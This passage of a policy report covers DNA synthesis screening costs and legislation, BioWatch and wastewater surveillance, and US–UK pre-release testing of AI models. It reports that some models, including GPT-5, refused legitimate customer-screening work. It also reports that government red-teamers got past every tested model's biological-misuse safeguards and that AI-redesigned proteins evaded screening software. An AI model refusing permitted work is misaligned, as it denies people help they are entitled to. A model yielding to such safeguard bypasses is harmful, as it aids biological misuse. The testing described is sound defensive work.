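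Screening is patchy outside the United States. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, which has no national policy on screening. These counts probably overstate the gap because they weight small and large suppliers equally, and some of the largest Chinese suppliers, including BGI, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. Some suppliers may also screen without advertising it.

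A better measure would be the share of orders that pass through a working check, but no public count exists. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for Sentinel Bio, a funder in this field. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Even if the first goal is met, almost a fifth of suppliers could still fail to screen orders, customers or both.

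### What screening costs and who pays

The software check is very cheap, and most of the expense comes from investigating customers. For gene-length orders (above 200 base pairs), Acelas and colleagues cite estimates of £0.10 an order for checking the sequence and £0.95 for checking the customer. If the software flags the order, the costs rise to £0.53 for the sequence and £73 for the customer.

If the £0.95 is just the £73 spread across all orders, suppliers flag about one order in 77. This figure is rough because the estimates come from different papers. But it suggests that a supplier who wants to save money should focus on reducing false alarms, because the automatic check already costs so little.

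At these rates, a million gene-length orders would cost about £1.05 million to screen. That may be a poor guide to the cost of NSTM-6, since the policy also covers much shorter sequences. Mehta and Hopkins say that short sequences make up a growing share of purchases. If these cost about as much to screen as long ones, screening will raise their price by a larger percentage.

AI could make the customer check cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern, to two human specialists and five AI models. The humans took an average of 15.6 minutes and cost $14.04 per customer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a person reviewing its report, took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18. It correctly decided whether to flag something about the customer 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the humans, a difference too small to be meaningful in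 a sample this size.

The saving would probably be smaller in practice. The cost figures leave out staff training, software development and any further correspondence with the customer. The sample included only people with a public record of research, who are easier to verify than students or new companies. When the researchers tested the AI set-ups on a fabricated customer, eight of the ten missed a central part of the deception. The human specialists were co-authors of the paper, and one of them builds compliance software for a living, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The team also had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because their biosecurity safeguards often made them refuse to help with customer screening.

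There appears to be no published figure for what a typical supplier spends on screening in a year. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says that low-cost tools have helped screening to spread and lists three that are free. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, calls screening "operationally costly" because it delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale. The two accounts are compatible, because free software removes only the smallest part of the cost and the supplier still has to pay for staff and lose some business.

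Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Researchers with little public record face longer checks, and Acelas and colleagues warn that this could particularly affect people in poorer countries. Universities will have to make sure their staff buy from certified suppliers, and Esvelt expects a great deal of extra work for their biosafety officers.

The cost to the federal government is also unclear. NSTM-6 directs NIST to write standards, verify screeners and test suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University says the agency has to do a lot in a short time and may not get the money. This dependence on funding is a weak point in the design, because researchers cannot buy from certified suppliers until the government has approved some.

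Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers, universities and government together spend $50 million a year on screening. Under the same assumptions as the earlier break-even calculations, screening pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.005 percentage points, one-fortieth of the 0.2% that forecasters gave after the laboratory trial. If only American deaths count, it has to lower the risk by 0.125 points, more than 60% of the total. The expert forecasts include no estimate of the effect of screening alone.

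### Paying to keep the software current

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that researchers have used AI to redesign harmful proteins in ways that got past screening software, and that developers then updated the software. This makes screening a continuing expense, like antivirus software. Someone has to look for new weaknesses, correct the software, test it again and make sure every supplier installs the new version. The estimates of cost per order leave out most of this work.

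NIST's budget therefore matters even after the policy is in full force. If Congress cut it, screeners could keep their approval while their software fell behind, and every supplier would still appear to comply. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years. NTI wants Congress to require one every two years, which is better but still slow compared with the pace of new AI models. Regular testing by NIST would catch problems sooner than either review, if NIST can afford it.

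### Why suppliers and AI executives want a law

Many DNA suppliers have asked to be regulated. According to Gammack, this is because a supplier that skips screening can win orders that a careful one delays or refuses. A law would impose the same costs on both. The preamble to NSTM-6 acknowledges the problem, but a rule for federally funded buyers cannot fully solve it.

AI executives have joined the campaign. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in the biotechnology magazine on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped to organise the letter. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA suppliers.

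Screening was easy for the AI companies to support because it costs them almost nothing. ChinaTalk also notes this and considers it an advantage, because a measure that does not slow AI development faces less resistance. A government should welcome the companies' support, but not as a substitute for safeguards on their own models.

Published objections mostly concern the form of regulation. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older article in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves on. It preferred voluntary guidelines encouraged by the government. The United States then relied on voluntary guidance for more than a decade. By 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, from December 2025, reaches a similar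 conclusion about the British and American systems, and adds that there was no agreed way to verify a supplier's claims. The worry about rigid rules is still a good reason to let a technical agency update the details, as NSTM-6 does.

Another objection is that regulation could protect large suppliers from smaller competitors, because a big company can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. AEI answers that free and inexpensive tools keep screening affordable, but those tools mainly check sequences, and on the figures above the customer check costs about nine times as much. Mehta and Hopkins give a more complete answer by proposing to encourage independent companies that check both sequences and customers for a fee. They also warn that requiring outside screening too soon could shrink the market. Whether 11 months is too soon will depend largely on how many screeners NIST can approve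 in that time.

Some biosecurity experts support screening but doubt that it deserves so much attention. Gronvall says there are other ways to alter DNA and that screening is one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Her argument for spending additional money on these measures is stronger if screening turns out to be more expensive than it looks.

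### Two bills and a policy that a president can undo

Only Congress can readily extend the requirement to private buyers. The White House can attach conditions to federal grants on its own authority, but a general duty on private companies needs a basis in law. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked the science office what additional legal authority, if any, it needed.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would also create a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill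 provides for audits and mock attacks and covers every supplier that sells to American customers.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. It appears to be the bill that ChinaTalk attributes to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, and describes as narrower than the Senate version. Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026, when NTI urged Congress to merge them and aim to enact the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

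Screening has support from both parties, but none of the several bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024 became law. Mehta and Hopkins blame general gridlock and disputes between committees more than hostility to screening. Legislators in California and New York have introduced their own bills. Gammack praises California for acting but says different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. State bills may still help if they persuade companies and Congress that one national law would be simpler.

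Until Congress acts, a later president can revise or withdraw NSTM-6. The 2024 framework was less than nine months old when Trump withdrew the order behind it, and suppliers then waited 21 months for a replacement. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned that such "policy whiplash" weakens the incentive to invest in screening.

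Screening has powerful supporters and few open opponents, and both Biden and Trump tied it to research funding. The political risk is unusual because it comes from the orders that screening policies rest on. The first framework was weakened because it rested on an AI order that Trump opposed for other reasons. NSTM-6 is more secure because it rests on an order about biological research, though a statute would make it more secure still.

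### How Europe and the United Kingdom compare

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the European Union, whoever the customer is. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual global revenue. Under NSTM-6, by contrast, the main penalty is that the buyer could lose funding.

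The proposal must pass the Union's legislative process before it binds anyone, and the text can still change. Acelas and colleagues thought that customer screening rules might arrive in late 2026, while Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. After adoption, suppliers may get more time to comply. Once in force, the law would be much harder to undo than an American executive policy, because no single leader could withdraw it.

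The United Kingdom acted sooner but with a weaker measure. In October 2024 it published guidance for suppliers and customers that covers both kinds of check and recommends closer scrutiny of riskier orders. Suppliers could use it immediately, but it is voluntary and was not made a condition of research funding, whereas the American framework of the same year was.

| Measure | Who must comply | What backs it | Timing |
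|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding and the False Claims Act | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All suppliers selling to American customers | A federal statute with audits | Not law by 12 November 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act proposal | All businesses making or selling nucleic acids in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
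| UK screening guidance | Nobody | Voluntary cooperation | Published October 2024 |

A screening requirement can stall when it is part of a larger bill. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require private suppliers to screen, but Mehta and Hopkins report that it has stalled over disputed provisions on genetically modified organisms. The European proposal carries a similar risk because it includes screening in a wide-ranging law on biotechnology. A separate screening bill would avoid that problem, but legislators would still have to find time for it.

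## Watching air, wastewater and travellers: BioWatch and its successors

If an attacker gets past order screening and releases an agent, a government can still limit the harm by detecting it quickly. The United States has tried to do this since 2003 with BioWatch, a network of air samplers in large cities. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it within 80 days and has struggled since to improve it or to show that it works. Newer programmes look for genetic material in sewage and samples from airline passengers, so they also help against natural outbreaks.

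### How BioWatch works

In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to offices in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his State of the Union address in January 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security soon had air samplers in 20 metropolitan areas. The department met an 80-day schedule by adapting equipment already used for other air monitoring, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. By 2005 the network covered more than 30 areas.

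BioWatch has about 600 collectors, most of them outdoors, that draw air through filters. Staff usually take the filters to a public health laboratory once a day. The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. PCR can find an organism only if someone has already designed a test for it, and BioWatch tests for five agents. If the first test is positive, the laboratory checks other parts of the agent's DNA before it declares an alarm. Local health officials and DHS then decide what to do.

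A BioWatch result arrives 12 to 36 hours after the agent reaches a filter. Sampling takes up to 24 hours, transport four and laboratory work eight.

Early detection matters most for anthrax, because antibiotics work much better before symptoms appear. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, modelled an anthrax attack in *BioWatch and Enhanced National Biosurveillance Resources* (2011). Under highly favourable assumptions, BioWatch let officials start handing out antibiotics two to three days sooner than if they had waited for hospitals to diagnose patients. Their committee was less confident that early detection would save lives in attacks with other agents.

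Early detection also saves lives only if medicine follows. GAO cites a model in which detecting an attack after two days and taking ten days to distribute medicine led to more deaths than detecting it after five days and distributing medicine in two days. A city could therefore lose more lives if it cut its distribution plans to buy faster detectors.

### False alarms

BioWatch raised 149 alarms between 2003 and 2014, and investigators linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. Many came from harmless relatives of the target organisms or from target organisms that occur naturally. DHS officials denied that these were "false positives", because the system had detected something real. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the term anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government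 watchdog finds* (2015). DHS's argument is reasonable as a defence of the laboratory test, but health officials need to know whether there has been an attack.

BioWatch raised few false alarms for the number of samples. If all 600 collectors had produced one sample a day for those 12 years, laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million and raised one false alarm for every 17,600. But attacks are so rare that an alarm is still hard to believe. BioWatch averaged about 12 false alarms a year, so if it also detected one real attack every hundred years, only about one alarm in 1,240 would be real.

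An official who receives a BioWatch alarm has good reason to wait for a second sign, but waiting uses up the time the system is supposed to save. Some officials told the National Academies that they might not start mass treatment without confirmed cases. An alarm can still help by prompting doctors to look for early cases and giving officials time to prepare medicines.

Nobody knows how reliably BioWatch would detect a real attack, because DHS cannot test it by releasing a dangerous agent in a city. DHS says the system can detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that DHS had never set the performance requirements needed to support that claim.

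### What BioWatch costs and what it would have to save

BioWatch had cost about $1 billion in total by 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012), and it cost nearly $87 million in the 2015 financial year. Cities and states also contribute staff time and laboratory space, though the National Academies found that these costs were small compared with local health budgets.

A National Academies committee calculated how many lives BioWatch would have to save to justify its cost. It estimated that ten more years of BioWatch would cost $600 million in present value, with later spending discounted. At $6.3 million per life, saving one life in each of those years would be worth $44.8 million in present value. BioWatch would therefore have to save an average of 600 ÷ 44.8, or about 13.4, lives a year. Because it can save lives only when there is an attack, the committee divided this figure by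 the yearly chance of an attack to find how many lives it would have to save per attack.

| Yearly chance of an attack that BioWatch could detect | Lives the current system must save in that attack | Lives the planned upgrade must save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 134 | 447 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,340 | 4,466 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13,398 | 44,661 |

If the chance of a detectable attack were 1 in 1,000, the current system would have to save more people than the 10,000 who would fall ill or die in the smallest attack that DHS says the system can detect. The true chance could be lower, because the attack would have to be a large airborne release of a listed agent that reaches a collector in a participating city.

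The table includes only deaths, so it understates what BioWatch might be worth, because early treatment would also prevent illness and disruption. The committee added that people may pay about twice as much to avoid risks they dread, which would halve the numbers in the table. Even then, BioWatch looks like good value only if large airborne attacks are much more likely than the record of past attacks would imply.

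### Upgrades that never arrived

In 2003, DHS began work on an automatic detector, called Generation 3, that would collect and analyse air without a laboratory and give a result in under six hours. DHS tested prototypes in 2010 and 2011 and cancelled the project in April 2014.

The projected cost of Generation 3 had grown by then. The National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) estimated it at about $200 million a year over ten years. A draft audit that the Los Angeles Times obtained in 2012 projected $3.1 billion for the first five years of operation, or $620 million a year. The final audit put the lifetime cost at $5.8 billion, and GAO said about $5.7 billion of that was still unspent. Cancelling Generation 3 after testing therefore avoided almost all of the cost.

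DHS had argued that automation would save money, but by its own estimates an automatic system would cost more in total than the current one. The current system tests the air once a day and costs $85 million a year. An automatic system would test six to eight times a day for $96 million, not counting the price of the machines, so each test would cost less. DHS found a saving only by comparing the automatic system with a manual one that tested three times a day, at $205 million. That comparison makes sense only if a city needs three tests a day, which DHS had not shown.

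Two later attempts also failed. DHS ended one in 2018 because it was neither technically feasible nor affordable. The other, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, used sensors that could not tell pollen or dust from dangerous agents. They detected simulated viral material in eight of 168 tests, according to the trade publication HSToday. DHS later paused that programme, as Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported. GAO had advised DHS in 2015 to establish what BioWatch could do before trying to upgrade it, and eventually closed that recommendation as "not implemented".

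BioWatch itself survived, and Al Mauroni, who has followed American biodefence for two decades, gives a political explanation in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026). Congress would not pay for a better system, he writes, but nobody wanted to close one that might detect an attack and then be blamed if an attack came. BioWatch is harder to cut than most biodefence programmes because it is visible and has a single purpose, so everyone would know who had switched it off.

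It is less clear who will manage BioWatch than whether it will survive. Congress broke up the DHS office that ran it and spread the office's work across the department, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026). The White House's 2027 budget proposal would re-establish the office inside the federal cybersecurity agency and keep funding BioWatch, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association. The network is still growing. In July 2026, St. Charles County in Missouri agreed to host at least three stations, paid for entirely by DHS. Two months later, DHS officials promised "large investments" in biosurveillance, and they are already testing several detection technologies in the New York subway (FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026)).

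### Reading everything in wastewater

PCR checks a sample for particular organisms, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in it. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes using this method on sewage. Researchers collected wastewater in several American cities, filtered it, extracted the DNA and RNA, and sequenced them on machines that read billions of fragments at once. This produced more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (genetic letters), which they used to train an AI model for pandemic monitoring.

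Software compares the fragments with the genomes of known organisms. Fragments of an unknown virus may match nothing, but the sequencer still records them, so analysts can see whether the same sequence becomes more common each week. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially, and so does the amount of viral material in the sewage, so analysts can notice a new agent before anyone has named it or designed a test for it. They can also search old data for an agent identified later, which BioWatch's tests do not allow. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed a worldwide network based on this method.

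A sequence that becomes more common might come from a harmless bacterium or a change in what a factory pours down the drain, so scientists still have to establish that the organism infects people. DHS is offering up to $999,990 in prizes for AI software that can help separate threats from this background, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (2026). DHS named eight finalists on 17 November 2026, Newsroom America (2026) reported.

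### What decides the cost of sequencing

The cost depends on how many places a government samples and how often, how many fragments it reads from each sample (the "sequencing depth"), and how early it wants to detect an infection. Sewage contains far more material from bacteria than from any human virus, so when few people are infected, a laboratory must read an enormous number of fragments to find even one from the virus.

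Simon Grimm and colleagues at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a SecureBio project, estimated how rare these fragments are by comparing wastewater studies. They calculated what share of the material would come from the COVID-19 virus if 1% of local people caught it in a week. The estimates ranged from about one fragment in 4 million to one in 2.6 billion, depending on the study. Laboratories prepare samples differently, and sewage varies from place to place.

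This 600-fold range makes any budget uncertain. Suppose a government samples 20 sites once a week and wants to find ten viral fragments when only 0.1% of people catch the virus in a week. If viral material falls in proportion to infections, the laboratory must read about 420 million fragments per sample in the best case and 263 billion in the worst. At an assumed price of $1,000 per billion fragments, the yearly cost of sequencing alone would be:

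- best case: $420 × 20 sites × 52 weeks = about $440,000;
- worst case: $263,000 × 20 sites × 52 weeks = about $274 million.

The first estimate is a tiny fraction of BioWatch's budget, and the second is three times that budget. Both leave out collection, staff and analysis. A government should therefore run a small trial at its own sites before committing to a national network, to find out which end of the range applies.

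A laboratory that sequences a sample twice as deeply can notice an infection when it is half as common, which is one doubling time earlier. If cases double every four days, sequencing ten times as deeply gives about 13 days' extra warning. Whether that is worth ten times the sequencing bill depends on what officials would do with the extra days.

Laboratories can also cut the cost by using chemical probes that pick out material from chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues estimated that this would make it 24 to 29 times cheaper to detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. But the probes find only viruses similar to the chosen ones, so using them loses much of sequencing's advantage over PCR.

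### Sampling travellers

Sampling at airports can reveal an infection before it spreads widely in the country. The CDC began its Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance programme in September 2021. Volunteers arriving on international flights gave nasal swabs. Laboratories tested the swabs for the COVID-19 virus and sequenced the positive samples. The programme reported the BA.2 and BA.3 variants seven and 43 days, respectively, before anyone else in the United States. It later added wastewater from aircraft, which covers more passengers without asking each one for a swab.

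These results show that testing travellers can provide early warning of new variants, but not that it would find an unknown virus, because the laboratories had first tested for a known one. Airport sampling also would not detect an outbreak that began inside the country until infected people started to travel, so it works best alongside sampling at sewage plants.

### Comparing the two on speed and politics

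BioWatch was quick to install, but in 2015, after 12 years, DHS still could not show what it could detect. If implementation includes showing that a measure works, BioWatch was still unfinished. The airport programme reported its first new variants within a few months. A system for finding unknown agents would take longer, because analysts need months of samples to learn what normal sewage looks like.

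BioWatch and wastewater monitoring both produce false alarms, but BioWatch's are harder to handle. Officials must decide how to respond to an anthrax alarm within hours, because exposed people may soon fall ill. When analysts see an unfamiliar sequence becoming more common in sewage, they can usually take another sample, look for it at other sites and ask hospitals about unusual illness before they warn the public. These checks take days, but there may be time for them if the outbreak is still small. Officials could still lose public trust if they announced every odd result.

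Sequencing sewage can pick up human DNA, which raises a privacy concern that BioWatch mostly avoids. A sample from a large treatment plant mixes material from thousands of people, but one from a single building or aircraft comes from a smaller group, and people might reasonably worry that police or insurers would want the data. A government can reduce this risk by deleting human sequences and banning any use except disease control, ideally before there is a scandal. Nasal swabs come from individuals, so consent matters more, and the American programme relies on volunteers.

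The greatest political risk to wastewater monitoring is that governments lose interest between outbreaks. The CDC's national wastewater system, which mainly uses targeted tests for known diseases, grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic and cost about $125 million a year. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut that to about $25 million. Cuts that interrupt sequencing do harm beyond the lost weeks of data, because analysts need a continuous record to recognise what is new.

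### Protection against natural epidemics

The best argument for monitoring wastewater and travellers is that it can be useful even without an attack. In 2022 British health officials found related polioviruses in London sewage and offered a vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine. They found no cases of paralysis. Nobody can prove that the campaign prevented any, but the warning gave officials time to act before any appeared.

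The National Academies cite an estimate that the 2003 SARS outbreak cost the world at least $40 billion. If a natural outbreak of that size happens once every 20 years, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and a monitoring programme costing $100 million a year would break even if it reduced that loss by 5%. As before, a government that counted only its own share of the loss would need a larger reduction. But natural outbreaks happen often enough for officials to learn whether the programme helps.

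BioWatch has almost no benefit for routine public health, because it looks for a few agents that rarely cause natural epidemics in cities. Local health departments resented this. Officials told the committee that they constantly faced immediate problems, such as food poisoning and sexually transmitted infections, and doubted that planning for a rare attack was worth their time. The committee recommended developing systems that could detect both attacks and natural outbreaks, so that the expensive equipment would be more cost-effective.

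### Detection after release

Monitoring detects an agent only after someone has released it. Wastewater detection can take a long time, because enough people must first become infected and shed the virus. Even the best monitoring system therefore cannot prevent all casualties. This is a good reason not to fund monitoring at the expense of prevention, but prevention will sometimes fail. In the example above, 13 days of extra warning would let officials begin responding when there were about a tenth as many cases.

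Systems designed for natural disease may miss an engineered agent. Hospital surveillance looks for familiar patterns of illness, and PCR can fail if the agent's DNA differs from the sequence the test targets. Wastewater sequencing is less vulnerable because it can detect agents nobody chose to test for, but it depends on infections spreading and reaching the sewage. An agent that does not pass from person to person, such as anthrax, might never produce a growing signal. Air sampling can in principle detect such an agent before anyone falls ill, so wastewater sequencing cannot fully replace BioWatch.

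Supporters add that monitoring may deter attackers by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed. The National Academies mention this possibility for BioWatch, but they describe an attacker who switches to another place or method that puts fewer lives at risk, which would reduce the harm without preventing the attack. Attackers must also know about the system and believe it works, and BioWatch's public record of false alarms and failed upgrades gives them little reason to believe that. A government should treat deterrence as a possible bonus and judge monitoring by how much time it saves and whether hospitals and health departments are ready to use that time.

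## Working with AI companies: testing agreements and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

AI companies can help while an attacker is still planning, which is earlier than air or wastewater sampling can, because they decide what their models will answer and can see what people ask. The American and British governments have mostly sought this help through voluntary agreements. This made the help quick and cheap to get, but either side can withdraw.

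### What each side brings

The main benefit for a government is access to models before their release, when testers can report problems while the company can still fix them. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers frequently give US government testers versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testers need these as well as the ordinary version, which they use to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

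Companies can also share their own test results, report users who seem to be planning harm, and give trusted researchers access with fewer biology filters. In July 2026 Google DeepMind launched a programme to prevent misuse of its models and help governments and scientists deal with outbreaks. The company claims more than 15 partnerships for this work, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Some companies also give help in kind, such as free use of their models or their engineers' time.

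Governments contribute knowledge that companies lack. A company cannot easily judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon if the relevant evidence is secret. DSIT, then Britain's science and technology department, said in a letter that experts at the country's AI Security Institute work closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess what AI can do in sensitive fields. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, with experts from across government.

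Sam Altman of OpenAI makes a similar case about AI's dangers. "No company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own," he said, as quoted in TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*. He has an interest in this view, since it makes taxpayers responsible for part of a problem that his products may worsen. But it's true that a company can't vaccinate a population or arrest anyone.

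### The terms of the agreements

The British institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At the Bletchley Park summit that November, major developers agreed to let government institutes test new models before release. The American and British institutes then agreed to exchange staff and run joint tests, as the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models* reported.

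The United States announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that does the testing, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not yet seen.

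Britain signed separate memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* is the most specific. It gives the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models and lasts 36 months. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* commits the two sides to work together on security risks, but this only "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Much of the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* concerns economic matters such as start-ups and infrastructure.

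None of the three memoranda is legally binding, so a company that stopped providing access would not be breaking the law, and the British government could not fine it.

The government's side has proved unstable too. DSIT, which signed the memoranda, ceased to exist in 2026. Its work is now split between two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page. The memorandum DSIT negotiated with Google DeepMind should still run until late 2028.

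### What the testers found in biology

The two governments published joint test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 a month later. Both sets of tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The biology tests included multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Such questions measure knowledge rather than laboratory skill.

Testing the safeguards has had clearer practical results. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025 that the two governments had tried to break their safeguards. The AI Security Institute says the aim is to help governments understand the risks and help developers secure their systems (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic rebuilt part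 of its filtering system after government testers got past it.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Expert testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

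This is better evidence for collaboration than a count of evaluations, because testers found faults and companies then fixed them. It is harder to say how much risk the fixes removed. A novice might have given up after an hour with either model, while a determined group could spend several days. The extra hours would stop only attackers with some skill and limited patience, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

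A government does not need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI, for example, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. But if testers find a fault in such a model, the developer can fix it only in future versions.

### An American centre that stopped publishing

The American centre now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story published by N+. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, which means the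 company spent the equivalent of the centre's annual budget every eight hours or less, on average.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. It hired one in April 2026 and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By August the centre had stopped publishing findings on particular AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

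Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre cannot delay a release, and a company has more reason to fix a problem if the public may hear about it, so the centre gave up much of its influence over companies that would rather ignore it when it stopped publishing.

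Some secrecy is necessary in biology because a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help others do the same. The centre could still publish whether it tested a model, whether it found a serious problem and whether the company fixed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's outputs on "institutional faith" alone. The same standard should apply to the institutions that test AI.

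A separate White House plan has the same weakness. On 3 August 2026 the administration announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or say what the tests would measure or when they would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework concerns models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), so a government worried about biology should not assume that it helps.

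The centre has so little money that it has to choose its biology tests carefully. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises it to identify the outcomes it most wants to prevent, work out which AI abilities would contribute to them, and test only those abilities. Companies already run long and costly sets of biology tests, so repeating them would add little.

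New tests can also take a long time to develop. Scale AI announced a partnership with the centre in February 2025, and its first product appeared 20 months later, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It is a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. This finding is useful, but the questions do not directly cover biological threats.

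The centre is still cheap enough to justify on modest assumptions. On the figures used earlier, spending $10 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.001 percentage points, or one two-hundredth of a 0.2% risk. If only American deaths count, the centre must remove an eighth of the risk to break even. That would be a lot to expect from tests that companies may ignore, but biology is only part of the centre's work, so the benefits of that part need not justify the whole budget.

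### Britain's package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million in spending, much of it on AI security. The parts most relevant to biology combine public money with contributions from companies.

| Part of the package | Value | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Public money |
| Biosurveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Public money |
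| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Public money, for work on all AI risks |
| OpenAI's contribution to the lab | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic's contribution to the lab | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access and technical support |

The first two rows make up the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Details of the company contributions come from the government's description of the lab, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds biological AI models, have also promised help but have not said how much it is worth.

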